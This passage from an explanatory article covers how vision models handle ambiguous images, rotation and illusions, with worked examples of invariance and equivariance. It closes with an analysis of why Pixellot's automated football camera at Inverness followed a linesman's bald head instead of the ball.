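Swapping other internal values showed that the effect came from information about the letter, which moved from the cue to the last position mainly between layers 15 and 20. The model's use of the picture changed little. Letter cues therefore mostly affect which word the model chooses. But these cues are hints about spelling, and a cue like "It's Easter." might affect the answer in a different way.

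To test the link with counting, the researchers copied the numbers for one patch at a time from a side-by-side picture into the run for an ambiguous one. A few patches made the answer "2" more likely relative to "1" and made the model more likely to continue with "and" than with a full stop. Most of these were not the patches that carried the bird or the rabbit. Counting and naming a single animal therefore share some but not all of their processing, since in another LLaVA model some patches strongly affected "and" but had little effect on the count.

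In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) looked for the choice one stage earlier, in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.6-7B. Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the encoder's numbers as a combination of a few features from a set of 65,536. Agate used ordinary pictures to select 15 features that were more active for ducks than for rabbits and 15 that were more active for rabbits. All twelve versions of the duck-rabbit activated both groups, although the model's captions usually mentioned only a duck. Agate concludes that the model selects one animal after the image encoder, in its language part.

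The test for "activated" was weak, however. A group of features counted as active if it exceeded its median level for pictures of the *other* animal, so about half of all plain ducks would count as activating the rabbit features. All twelve pictures passed, which is more than half, but they are variants of one design, so they are not independent results.

Agate provides better evidence by artificially strengthening the rabbit features, which changed a third of the captions to "rabbit". The model could therefore use this information, even if it didn't normally determine the caption. The same method never made the model choose between "young" and "old" for the drawing of the two women. For ten of Agate's 83 images, captions almost always avoided both interpretations, but the model chose one whenever the question offered only those two. The wording of a question can thus make the model appear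 to have a definite interpretation.

### Have the models memorised the duck-rabbit?

These models are trained on data from the internet, where the duck-rabbit and explanations of it are common. A model could therefore give a human-like answer because it has learned what people write about the picture. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this with pictures that resemble famous illusions but are not illusions. One was the head of an ordinary duck, with the question "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" Another showed two lines that looked unequal because they were unequal.

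Ullman tested eight models on ten illusions. The strongest three, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, generally recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the imitations as illusions. When the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, they treated nearly all the imitations as illusions. They also described some simple control pictures, such as plain straight lines, as illusions. With one imitation per illusion, the sample is too small for precise error rates, but the results show that a correct description of a famous illusion is poor evidence of how a model processed the picture.

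The objection has less force against Takatsuki and colleagues. None of the models they tested identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked for a general description. The main results also held for newly generated images, which did not exist when the models were trained, so the models can't have memorised how people respond to them. But these models are small and open, with at most 13 billion weights, and most are several years old. More capable models may have learned more about famous pictures.

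Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, found signs of this in GPT-5. They altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, for example by making two equal circles unequal. GPT-5's accuracy was 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the altered versions. On control pictures without the misleading surroundings, its accuracy fell much less, from 96.6% to 52.2%, so difficulty in seeing the change can't explain the whole drop. Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge greatly improved its answers for altered size illusions but made its answers for the originals far worse. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell less than GPT-5's, from 67.9% to 27.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered pictures than on the originals.

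More recent models use the picture as well as memory. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some pictures reversed the misleading elements, which should lead people to make the opposite error. When Sonnet could reason before answering, its responses depended on what was in the picture for 16 of the 25 illusions. It also judged real differences of 10% almost perfectly. But for five figures, at least one of the models gave the usual illusion answer even when Watanabe had removed the cause of the illusion. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs suggest an undrawn triangle. Turning the notches outwards removes the triangle, but the models still reported one in at least 90% of cases.

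Misleading photographs are harder for models to memorise than textbook illusions. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 such photographs of real scenes and wrote questions with definite answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% correctly and GPT-5.5 59%, compared with 33% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of the small models that Agate and Takatsuki and colleagues examined. On photographs in which one thing looks like another, the kind closest to the duck-rabbit, GPT-5.5 scored 69% and LLaVA 37%. Because the gap is so large, findings about LLaVA may not apply to the leading models.

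None of these three studies of newer models used the duck-rabbit, and Watanabe left out ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer. A large model that recognises the drawing and repeats what it has learned about it may give the same answer at every angle. That would look like invariance to rotation, but the model could still label a newly generated duck-rabbit differently when the image is turned.

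## Why turning an image can change its label

If Woolf's conjecture about the duck-rabbit was right, Google's service should also have had trouble labelling rotated pictures that have only one correct interpretation. In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) turned 100 street-view photographs through a full circle in steps of 3 degrees and compared the labels at each angle with those for the upright photograph. After small turns the service returned fewer labels with high confidence scores, and after large turns it failed to return most of the original labels.

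The new labels could still be correct. One photograph's top label changed from "landmark" to "architecture" at 120 degrees, and another's changed from "metropolitan area" to "architecture" at 315 degrees. The researchers' error measure did not account for labels with similar meanings. The turned photographs also had black padding that the originals lacked. The study is good evidence that the labels were unstable, but it doesn't measure how often they became wrong.

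### Invariance and equivariance

Let *f* be a model, *x* an image and *T* a change to the image, such as a rotation or a shift. The model is invariant to the change if its output stays the same:

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

It is equivariant if its output changes in the same way as the image:

$$f(Tx) = T f(x)$$

A classifier for photographs of animals should usually be invariant to rotation, because an upside-down cat is still a cat. A detector should be equivariant to shifts, so if a ball moves ten pixels to the left, its predicted location should too. Neither property makes a model accurate. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly invariant.

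Convolutional networks are equivariant to shifts largely by design, because each filter slides over the whole picture with the same weights. For example, a picture of 5 by 5 pixels might have a dark column (0) on the left and bright pixels (1) everywhere else. A filter two pixels wide, with weights −1 and 1, subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. It returns 1 at the edge between dark and bright and 0 elsewhere. All five rows are identical, so the table shows only one of them as the edge moves to the right.

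| Shift | Row of pixels | Filter output | Every second value | Blurred, then every second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 0.5 0 |
| 1 pixel | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 | 0.25 0.25 |
| 2 pixels | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0.5 |

The filter's output moves with the edge, so it is equivariant, but its total is invariant because it stays at 1 wherever the edge is. Many classifiers use this invariance by averaging each filter's output over the whole picture just before the last layer.

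Most networks also downsample, discarding some positions between layers to save computation. The fourth column shows only the first and third values of the filter output. The edge disappears when the picture moves by one pixel and comes back when it moves by two. Many networks instead keep the larger value of each pair, which would preserve the edge here but leave it in the same place after the first shift. Azulay and Weiss drew attention to this problem in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). Zhang's remedy, in *Making convolutional networks shift-invariant again* (2019), is to blur the values before discarding any. In the last column, each value is first replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The edge then passes gradually from one position to the next, and the total stays at 0.5.

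The filter is not equivariant to rotation. A quarter turn clockwise moves the dark column to the top. Every row now consists of identical pixels, so the filter returns 0 everywhere, whereas equivariance would require a horizontal line of ones. A second filter, with −1 above 1, would detect the turned edge. But training produces that filter only if it lowers the loss, and the network's design does not make later layers treat the two filters alike.

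Vision transformers, the image encoders in most vision-language models, have no built-in equivariance even to shifts, as Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. These transformers cut the picture into fixed patches and usually add learned numbers that mark each patch's position. Moving the picture by a few pixels slightly changes the contents of every patch. Any stability the models have under shifts and rotations comes mostly from their training images.

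### Unusual poses and small turns

The best-known experiments on this weakness are several years old and used classifiers that are no longer the strongest. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on pictures rendered from 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories that occur in traffic, such as a school bus, a cab and a traffic light. With each object at random angles, positions and distances, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object. The artificial look of the pictures was not the main problem, because the classifier labelled 83% of them correctly when they showed the objects from common viewpoints, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs.

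That figure isn't an error rate for ordinary photographs, because the random placements included objects far from the camera or partly outside the frame. But the classifier did much better with ball-like objects, which look similar from every side. This suggests that unfamiliar views caused many of the errors. Wrong labels tended to have lower confidence scores than correct ones, with a median of 0.21 against 0.41, but each object received some wrong labels with scores above 0.7.

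To measure sensitivity to small changes, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and altered one quantity at a time. The smallest turn that changed the label was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. Moving the object 2 pixels sideways could also change it. However, these starting poses came from the random search, and their confidence scores were so low that many of them probably lay close to a decision boundary. A small turn would be less likely to change the label of a bus photographed from the front in good light.

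Turning an object in depth also changes which of its outlines and surfaces are visible, whereas rotating a picture of it only moves them. An overturned bus shows its underside, which may not appear in any training photograph, and hides parts that do appear in them.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. A standard ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 76.0% of the original photographs and 63.4% after a random rotation and shift. The researchers also tested each photograph in 775 combinations of angle and position, and the classifier labelled 31.4% of the photographs correctly in every combination.

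The random result is a better estimate of how often a classifier will make mistakes when someone holds a camera slightly crooked. The worst-case result measures how often at least one nearby angle causes an error. The angles that caused errors were often scattered, so a label could be right at one angle, wrong at a slightly larger one and right again beyond that. If a video camera moved a little, such a classifier could switch labels repeatedly even though the object stayed the same.

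Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, which could account for part of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a wide black border around each photograph, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new classifiers on bordered photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% after a random rotation and shift. In another experiment, they filled the empty space with a mirror image of the photograph. Classifiers trained with one kind of filling did much worse with the other, so they were using the filling as a feature.

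### People do better if they have time

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and in unusual poses, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Twenty-four people took the test with unlimited time, and also with each picture shown for only 150 or 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts visual processing.

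| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five image classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with unlimited time were as accurate with unusual poses as with upright ones, but with only 40 milliseconds they did little better than the classifiers. The extra time might allow the brain to gather more evidence, or to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. An ordinary classifier makes a single pass through its layers, however difficult the picture. Turning an object may barely affect people's accuracy when they have enough time, but it does slow them down. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Pierre Jolicoeur in which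 people took longer to name a sketched object the further it was turned from upright.

People given limited viewing time and classifiers had similar scores but made different mistakes. The classifiers labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people got it right. People who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds often chose "lampshade", a mistake the classifiers didn't make.

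The choice of pictures put the models at some disadvantage. The researchers chose the poses with another network, EfficientNet, and 45 of the 96 unusual ones were poses it had mislabelled. On the other 51, the five classifiers averaged 80%, but people were still nearly perfect. Gemini's result shows that a model can match people on this test. Its developers may have trained it on more rotated objects, or even on these ones, since the 3D models of the objects were available online.

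Newer models also name turned objects well, though the evidence is less direct. Qiu and colleagues rotated pictures by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro which of seven objects each picture showed. Both models named every photographed object correctly, and at least 94% of the sketched ones. But each question also included the upright picture, so a model could have named the object from that alone.

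The models did worse when Qiu and colleagues asked whether one picture was a rotated copy of the other. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated photographs, 85% of the sketches and only 53% of printed letters in Times New Roman. The researchers conclude that models rely on recognising familiar things instead of comparing shapes. Gemini's results fit that explanation, since it did better with Times New Roman than with handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. But GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the rotated handwritten characters, a higher share than for Times New Roman. Some of the errors may also come from how the models interpret the question. After two worked examples, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of rotated Malayalam letters, up from 34%, with hardly any more false matches.

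### Photographs that are stored sideways

Some rotated pictures reach a model because of an ordinary software mistake. A camera sensor delivers its rows of pixels in the same order however the user holds the camera. Many phones and cameras therefore save a portrait photograph sideways and add an orientation tag to the file's Exif metadata, recording how to turn the picture for display. Photo viewers usually apply the tag, so the user sees an upright picture.

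Geitgey explains in *The Dumb Reason Your Fancy Computer Vision App Isn't Working* that most Python libraries for image data ignore the orientation tag and load the pixels exactly as the camera stored them. The developer checks the file in a viewer and sees an upright goose, but the model receives one lying on its side. Geitgey found that even Google's demonstration of its image service mishandled the tag in 2019. The service still detected some of the animals in a sideways photograph, but gave them only the general label "Animal".

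The remedy is to turn the pixels as the tag specifies before the image reaches the model, then delete the tag so that no later program turns them again. Developers should do this before they try retraining the model, because otherwise they may blame the training images for an error in loading the file. It can't help when the camera was tilted or the photo shows an overturned bus, because the tag covers only quarter turns and mirror images of the whole picture.

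### Three remedies

Rotated training images are the simplest remedy for a sensitive model. They worked well on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, where Engstrom and colleagues raised accuracy after a random turn and shift from 61% to 91%. On ImageNet, the gains were smaller and had a cost:

| Training on ImageNet | Original photographs | Random turn and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
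| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random turns and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten turns and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

The second classifier did slightly better on altered photographs than on the originals, possibly because nearly all its training pictures had black borders, which made a picture without one unusual. For the third classifier, the researchers made ten altered versions of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. This concentrates training on the angles the classifier handles worst, but it takes about six times as long. They also had the trained classifier label several slightly altered copies of each picture and used the most common label. Together, the two methods raised worst-case accuracy to 56%.

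Such training helps less with turns in depth. Alcorn and colleagues trained a classifier on random poses of their 30 objects, which cut its error rate on new poses of those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same categories, the error rate was still 89%. The classifier had learned what those particular buses and cabs look like from below, which helped little with other buses and cabs. A much larger collection of 3D objects might narrow the gap.

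Another approach is to build equivariance into the network. In the 5-by-5 example, the network would use four copies of the edge filter, one for each quarter turn, and replace negative outputs with zero. For the original picture, only the first copy responds, with a total of 5 over the five rows. After a quarter turn, a different copy responds, also with a total of 5. The sum over all four copies is therefore invariant to quarter turns, and the network has to learn the edge only once. For other angles, the invariance is only approximate because the turned pixels don't line up with the grid.

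Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, recently extended this idea to transformers, building some that are equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. Another version uses hexagonal patches, which allow turns of 60 degrees. They tested these on aerial photographs, deliberately using little training data, which gives a network few chances to learn the symmetry from examples. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, also recommend built-in equivariance for aerial and medical images, where objects have no natural upright position. Equivariance is less clearly useful for street photographs, since cars are seldom upside down and a network can benefit from learning that.

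The last option is to correct a photograph's orientation before classifying it. Apte and colleagues trained a separate network on 41,372 street-view images to estimate the angle of a photograph to the nearest degree. They then turned the rotated photograph back before sending it to Google's service, which returned mostly the same labels as for the original. This works even when the developer can't retrain the classifier. The correction sometimes left a photograph upside down, so the researchers ran each one through the network twice. Street scenes are also an easy case, because buildings and the ground show which way is up, while a tabletop photographed from above may have no such clue.

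### The difference between 6 and 9

Full invariance to rotation is the wrong goal when a turn changes the correct answer. In many typefaces, a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. If *R* is that half turn, an invariant classifier must satisfy

$$f(\text{9}) = f(R\,\text{6}) = f(\text{6})$$

An upside-down 9 can look identical to a 6, so a classifier that sees only the image has to give both digits the same label, and at least one of them will be wrong. More training data can't solve this. If a developer trains a classifier on digits at every angle, identical pictures will appear with the label "6" and with the label "9". When both digits are equally common, the classifier gets the lowest possible loss by giving each label a confidence score of 0.5.

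Engstrom and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by no more than 30 degrees, too little to turn an upright 6 into a 9. Training on randomly turned and shifted digits raised worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96%. A developer who wants a digit reader to tolerate crooked handwriting should therefore ask for invariance only up to an angle that leaves the labels correct.

Equivariance avoids this drawback because it preserves information about orientation. In the network with four copies of each filter, a 6 and a 9 activate different copies. Adding the copies together discards the difference, but a designer can keep them separate up to the last layer so that the network can learn during training how to use them. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) makes a similar point about telling a rotated object from its mirror image, which requires a model to retain some information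 about the object's pose.

Sometimes a digit's shape isn't enough to identify it. A 6 on a loose tile can equally well be a 9, which is why makers of billiard balls often underline these digits. Correcting the orientation first doesn't help, because deciding which way up the tile should be is the same as deciding which digit it shows. For a photograph of a house number, the orientation tag may show which way up the image should be, and a program that ignores the tag can label a 6 as a 9 with high confidence.

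### Recognising which way up a picture is

To handle such cases, a model has to detect how an image is turned as well as recognise its contents at any angle. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the rotation of photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. On a set of 50 photographs, people identified the rotation correctly at least 97% of the time at every angle. GPT-5 was correct for all the upright photographs and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% at 90 degrees and 59% at 270. The last two figures average 50%, which is what a model would score if it always detected that a picture was on its side but guessed the direction at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar trouble.

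Niu and colleagues found a way to use the models' better performance on upright and upside-down pictures. They turned each picture three more times, asked the model for the angle of every copy, subtracted the turns they had added and took the most common answer. Whatever the original angle, two of the four copies are upright or upside down. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but any gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270, and vice versa. By contrast, a 2026 thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, reports that fine-tuning on rotated images stabilised the descriptions that Google's Gemma-3 gives of them. The two results are compatible, because a model can describe a rotated image consistently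 without being able to name its angle.

Eye charts that show the letter E facing different directions are an even purer test, because the direction is all the model has to identify. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found that commercial models were highly accurate when the E faced right, as it does in print, and that their errors mostly fell on a single direction. The study attributes this to the image encoder, which is trained to match pictures with captions. Captions rarely mention which way something faces, so the encoder may preserve little information about direction.

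*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) tested that explanation on three versions of LLaVA and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and rejected it for these models. The orientation of familiar objects could be recovered from the encoders' output to within 3 degrees, so the information reaches the language model, which doesn't use it well. The study doesn't establish why, but suggests that the information may be spread too thinly across the encoder's numbers.

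Reading a rotated picture and working out what a rotation would produce are also separate abilities. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open models on strings of characters that remain readable upside down, such as 68, which becomes 89. Seven models read about 90% or more of the strings correctly in either orientation. When the models were shown only one orientation and asked what the string would become after a half turn, the best was right 6% of the time. The models also did badly when given the string as typed text, so poor vision can't be the only cause.

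## The football camera that followed a linesman's head

The software at Inverness had to pick out one small round object in a wide picture that contained several, and it sometimes picked the wrong one. Orientation might explain the duck-rabbit's changing label, but it can't explain this error, because a football looks much the same whichever way it turns.

### What viewers saw

Inverness Caledonian Thistle drew 1–1 with Ayr United on Saturday 24 October 2020. Covid rules kept supporters out of the stadium, and those without a season ticket paid £10 for the stream. Advanced Television's *International streaming platform for Scottish Championship* (2020) had reported eight days earlier that every ground in the division now had fixed, unmanned cameras made by Pixellot. Inverness had run two test events at its stadium and called them successful.

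The most detailed account of the match is the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. The autumn sun was reflecting off the head of the linesman on the main-stand side, and the camera turned away from the ball towards him. Viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal. The commentator told them what was happening and apologised.

Accounts differ on how often this happened. The league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras", while one viewer complained on the club's Facebook page that they had seen the ball for only half the match. STV News wrote that the camera followed the head "intermittently". SB Nation's *Soccer match ruined when AI-controlled camera mistakes ref's bald head for ball* (2020) described "90 minutes of head watching", which contradicts both Scottish reports. Coberly, in *AI-powered camera zooms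 in on bald head instead of soccer ball*, wrote that it happened dozens of times, based on a fan's highlight video. A compilation of errors shows that the error recurred, but not how much of the match it took up, because it leaves out the stretches when the camera worked.

The league and the viewer might both be right that individual lapses were short, but it would take many of them, not "a few", to fill 45 minutes. The league had an interest in playing the problem down, and the viewer was annoyed enough to demand a human operator for the next match. The viewer's estimate may also include times when the camera lost the ball for some other reason. Timing the errors on a full recording would resolve the disagreement, but none of these reports includes such timings.

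### Pixellot's explanation

James Vincent's *AI camera operator repeatedly confuses bald head for soccer ball* (The Verge, November 2020) reported Pixellot's explanation that the linesman's head looked like the ball, the camera angle made the head seem to be inside the pitch, and the yellow match ball added to the confusion. The company told The Verge that it had fixed the error shortly after the game, but the article doesn't say how.

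The yellow ball could have mattered in two ways. It may have looked more like the linesman's head than a white ball would, since yellow may be closer to the colour of sunlit skin. Or Pixellot may have trained its model mostly on white balls, in which case this distribution shift would have given the real ball a low confidence score whatever the linesman looked like. The sunlight mentioned by the Courier may also have contributed, though it is not part of the explanation that Vincent reported.

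Pixellot has not made the model or its training data public, so outsiders can't check the company's explanation. A direct test would run the same model on the Inverness footage after changing one thing at a time, such as recolouring the ball white or giving the linesman a hat. Without such a test, the explanation is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but it is unconfirmed.

The same caution applies to the error rate the company implied. A spokesperson told The Verge that Pixellot had produced about 50,000 games in the previous month and that one of them had a tracking problem. The company seems to have counted only problems that drew complaints, rather than checking the games. The league's statement referred to "cameras" in the plural, so other grounds may have had trouble too.

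### A fixed unit and a moving crop

The camera at Inverness followed the linesman without physically turning. According to Inverness Caledonian Thistle's *Today's match against Ayr United will be available to non-season ticket holders*, the system is a single unit in a central position, containing three cameras side by side. Software stitches their pictures into a panorama, then cuts out a rectangle and sends only that part to viewers. Moving the rectangle sideways looks like panning, and shrinking it looks like zooming in.

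Pixellot's patent, *Method and system for automatic television production* (2019), describes how such a system can work. The software aligns the overlapping pictures, blends the pixels near each seam and evens out differences in colour. It searches the panorama for the ball and the players, tracks them and calculates where to place the rectangle. The patent can't show which step failed, because it covers what the company wanted to protect, which may differ from what it installed in Scotland in 2020.

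The lenses cover the whole pitch, so they can capture play that viewers never see. The system in the patent also stores camera data for replays. If the unit at Inverness kept its full panorama, someone could have recovered the build-up to Ayr's goal after the match by selecting a different part of the image.

The arrangement also limits picture quality, since enlarging part of a panorama adds no detail. In 2025 the Scottish club Clyde replaced its Pixellot cameras with "a video camera". Its announcement, *Clyde TV Live Offers Away Matches For 2025-26* (2025), promised a clearer and closer view but did not mention tracking errors.

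### How the head can get the higher score

DeepBall, a network by Komorowski and colleagues, is a published example of the detection step, though nothing suggests that Pixellot used it. DeepBall finds the ball in single video frames by returning only the location with the highest confidence, if that confidence passes the threshold. The researchers listed heads among the objects that can resemble a ball a year before the match at Inverness.

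A bald head resembles a football mostly because both appear so small in the footage. Komorowski, Kurzejamski and Sarwas (2019) report in *FootAndBall* that in long-shot recordings the ball may be only 8 pixels across on the far side of the pitch and 20 on the near side. At that size, either object appears as a pale, rounded patch with few of the details that distinguish a football from a head.

Suppose a detector gives the linesman's head a score of 0.55 and the ball 0.40, with a threshold of 0.30. The scores don't have to add up to 1 because they belong to different locations. Both pass the threshold, and the detector returns the head because it has the higher score. Changing the threshold can't make the detector choose the ball. At 0.50 only the head passes, and at 0.60 neither passes, so the detector reports no ball.

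The detector in this example scores the linesman's head above the ball, but correcting that order would not be enough to prevent the error. Vorobev, Prosvetov and Daou (2025), in *Real-time Localization of a Soccer Ball from a Single Camera*, estimate that players, goalposts or referees completely hide the ball about half the time. Even a detector that always scored a visible ball above a head would return the linesman's head whenever the ball was hidden, unless the head's score fell below the threshold.

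DeepBall's results show why a camera system shouldn't act on single frames. It gave the right answer for 95.1% of test frames, including frames with no ball. At 25 frames per second, a 4.9% error rate means an average of more than one wrong frame every second. Typical false positives included players' white socks and clutter outside the pitch. Using more of the surrounding image helped the network distinguish such things from the ball.

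Taking the top candidate in each frame is still common. *BMASH* (2026), a system that finds headers in football video, keeps only the most confident ball candidate per frame and doesn't use neighbouring frames to correct it. But it combines the ball locations with the output of a second network that analyses the action, so one wrong location does less damage than in a system that uses it to frame the picture.

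### A head outside the pitch that appears inside it

A system can try to avoid such errors by discarding candidates for the ball that are outside the pitch. To do this, it has to convert positions in the image into positions on the ground. According to Pixellot, an installer mounts the unit at midfield, high enough to cover all four corners, and calibrates it once, in 15 to 20 minutes. The patent describes calibration using points whose real positions are known, such as the corners, the penalty spot and the points where lines cross.

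*Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) describes the usual way to convert a position in an image to a position on the ground. The software takes the point where each detected object touches the ground and multiplies that point's image coordinates by a calibration matrix. This works for a ball on the grass and for a person's feet, but a head is well above the ground, so the conversion places it too far from the camera.

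Here is an illustrative case, with round numbers rather than measurements from Inverness. A camera is 10 metres up, and a linesman stands 15 metres away along the ground. The top of his head is at 1.8 metres. A straight line from the camera to his head drops 8.2 metres over those 15 metres. If it continues at the same slope, it needs a little over 3 metres more to drop the remaining 1.8. With *h* for the height of the camera, *z* for the height of the head and *d* for the distance along the ground, the extra distance is

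$$d\,\frac{z}{h-z} = 15 \times \frac{1.8}{10-1.8} \approx 3.3 \text{ metres}$$

The head therefore covers a patch of ground about 3.3 metres beyond the linesman. If he is 1 metre outside the touchline nearest the camera, that patch is 2.3 metres inside the pitch. For the linesman on the opposite side, the same error shifts the apparent position farther outside the pitch. The table assumes a pitch 68 metres wide and puts each linesman 1 metre outside his touchline.

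| Point in the image | True distance from camera | Calculated distance | Calculated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near linesman's feet | 15 m | 15 m | 1 m outside the pitch |
| Near linesman's head | 15 m | 18.3 m | 2.3 m inside the pitch |
| Far linesman's head | 85 m | 103.7 m | 19.7 m outside the pitch |

A boundary rule would exclude one linesman's head and accept the other's. This fits Pixellot's remark about the camera angle if the unit was on the main-stand side, where the linesman was. Raising the camera would help, but even at a height of 20 metres the head would still appear half a metre inside the pitch. Lowering it to 5 metres at the same distance would increase the error to 8.4 metres.

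A stricter boundary that ignored a strip just inside the touchline would exclude the near linesman's head, but also the real ball whenever play went there. The two cases can't be separated from the image alone because, as Vorobev and colleagues explain, one camera gives the direction to an object but not its distance. Their program therefore considers positions every 3 centimetres along the line of sight, from the ground up to the camera, and uses other evidence to choose between them.

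*SoccerNet-v3D* (2025) estimates a ball's distance from its known diameter and its width in pixels. In principle, this could rule out any object that is the wrong size for its supposed position. In the example, though, the linesman's head is 0.82 times as far from the camera as the ground behind it. A football 22 centimetres across on that ground would look as wide as an 18-centimetre object where his head is. Human heads are about that size, so the head would probably pass this check.

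### Following the ball from frame to frame

A ball can't jump from one end of the pitch to the other between two frames, so its earlier path is evidence about where it is now. Tarashima, Haq and colleagues (2023), in *Widely Applicable Strong Baseline for Sports Ball Detection and Tracking*, point out that relying on confidence within a single image is error-prone when ball-like objects appear. Their method predicts the next position from the last three:

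$$\hat{p}_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_t$$

Here *p* is the ball's position, *v* its estimated velocity and *a* its estimated acceleration, all in pixels and frames. The method discards candidates too far from the prediction and picks the remaining candidate with the highest confidence.

Suppose the ball was 400, 412 and 424 pixels from the left edge in the last three frames. It is moving 12 pixels per frame, so the program predicts 436 for the next one. In that frame, the detector finds the ball at 437 with a score of 0.40 and the head at 900 with a score of 0.55. If the program rejects anything more than 100 pixels from the prediction, it drops the head and keeps the ball, although the head has the higher score.

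The same rule can also make an error last longer. When a player hides the ball for a while, the program may find no candidate near the predicted position and have to search the whole picture again. If it settles on the head, its predictions then follow the head. When the ball reappears several hundred pixels away, the program rejects the ball as too far from the expected path. Pixellot's patent includes a comparable check, which estimates how likely the ball is to be at a given location based on its earlier path. It is unknown whether the system at Inverness used this check, but it would not have ruled out the error.

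Checking how an object moves can also help. Komorowski and colleagues planned to combine several frames so their detector could tell a moving ball from static objects such as advertisements and spare balls. *A Tracking System For Baseball Game Reconstruction* (2020) assumes the ball travels at a certain minimum speed, partly because the pitcher's hand looks much like the ball at release. In football, a minimum speed would exclude a linesman standing still, but also a ball waiting for a free kick.

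A running linesman is harder to exclude. In the projection example, movement at head height appears 1.22 times as fast when projected onto the ground, so a linesman running at 5 metres per second looks like a ball rolling at 6.1, an ordinary speed for a pass. If the software knew the head's height, it could tell it from a ball, because a ball dropped from 1.8 metres reaches the ground in about 0.6 seconds and the head stays up. But with a single camera, the software can't rule out that the object is rolling along the grass a few metres further away. Similar errors occur in table tennis, where *BlurBall* (2025) still mistakes white shoes, hands and logos for the ball, in some cases because of how they move.

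Pixellot's systems can also use later frames when choosing what to show. *Can Robotic Cameras Replace Human Camera Operators?* (Pixellot, 2022) describes a five-second delay before the software chooses a picture. Viewers don't notice the delay because internet broadcasts already run about twenty seconds late. In one example, similar to the Inverness case, the match ball disappears and the software follows a second ball that a substitute is using to warm up on the sideline. In The Broadcast Bridge's *Can Automated Production Replace the Sports Camera?*, Pixellot's chief technology officer, Gal Oz, explains that if the match ball reappears within five seconds, the system can correct the mistake before anyone sees it.

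Waiting helps only if the software recognises the real ball when it returns. If a yellow ball keeps scoring lower than the linesman's head, five more seconds of video will not correct the error. Vorobev and colleagues tested delays in their own system. With a delay of 50 frames, or two seconds, it placed the ball within half a metre of its true position 59% of the time, up from 50% with a delay of one frame. The share within 8 metres was 71% in both cases. The longer delay made good estimates more precise but did not reduce the number of large errors, which are the ones that would move the broadcast picture away from the play. Their test covered only 30 minutes of football, and another system might gain more.

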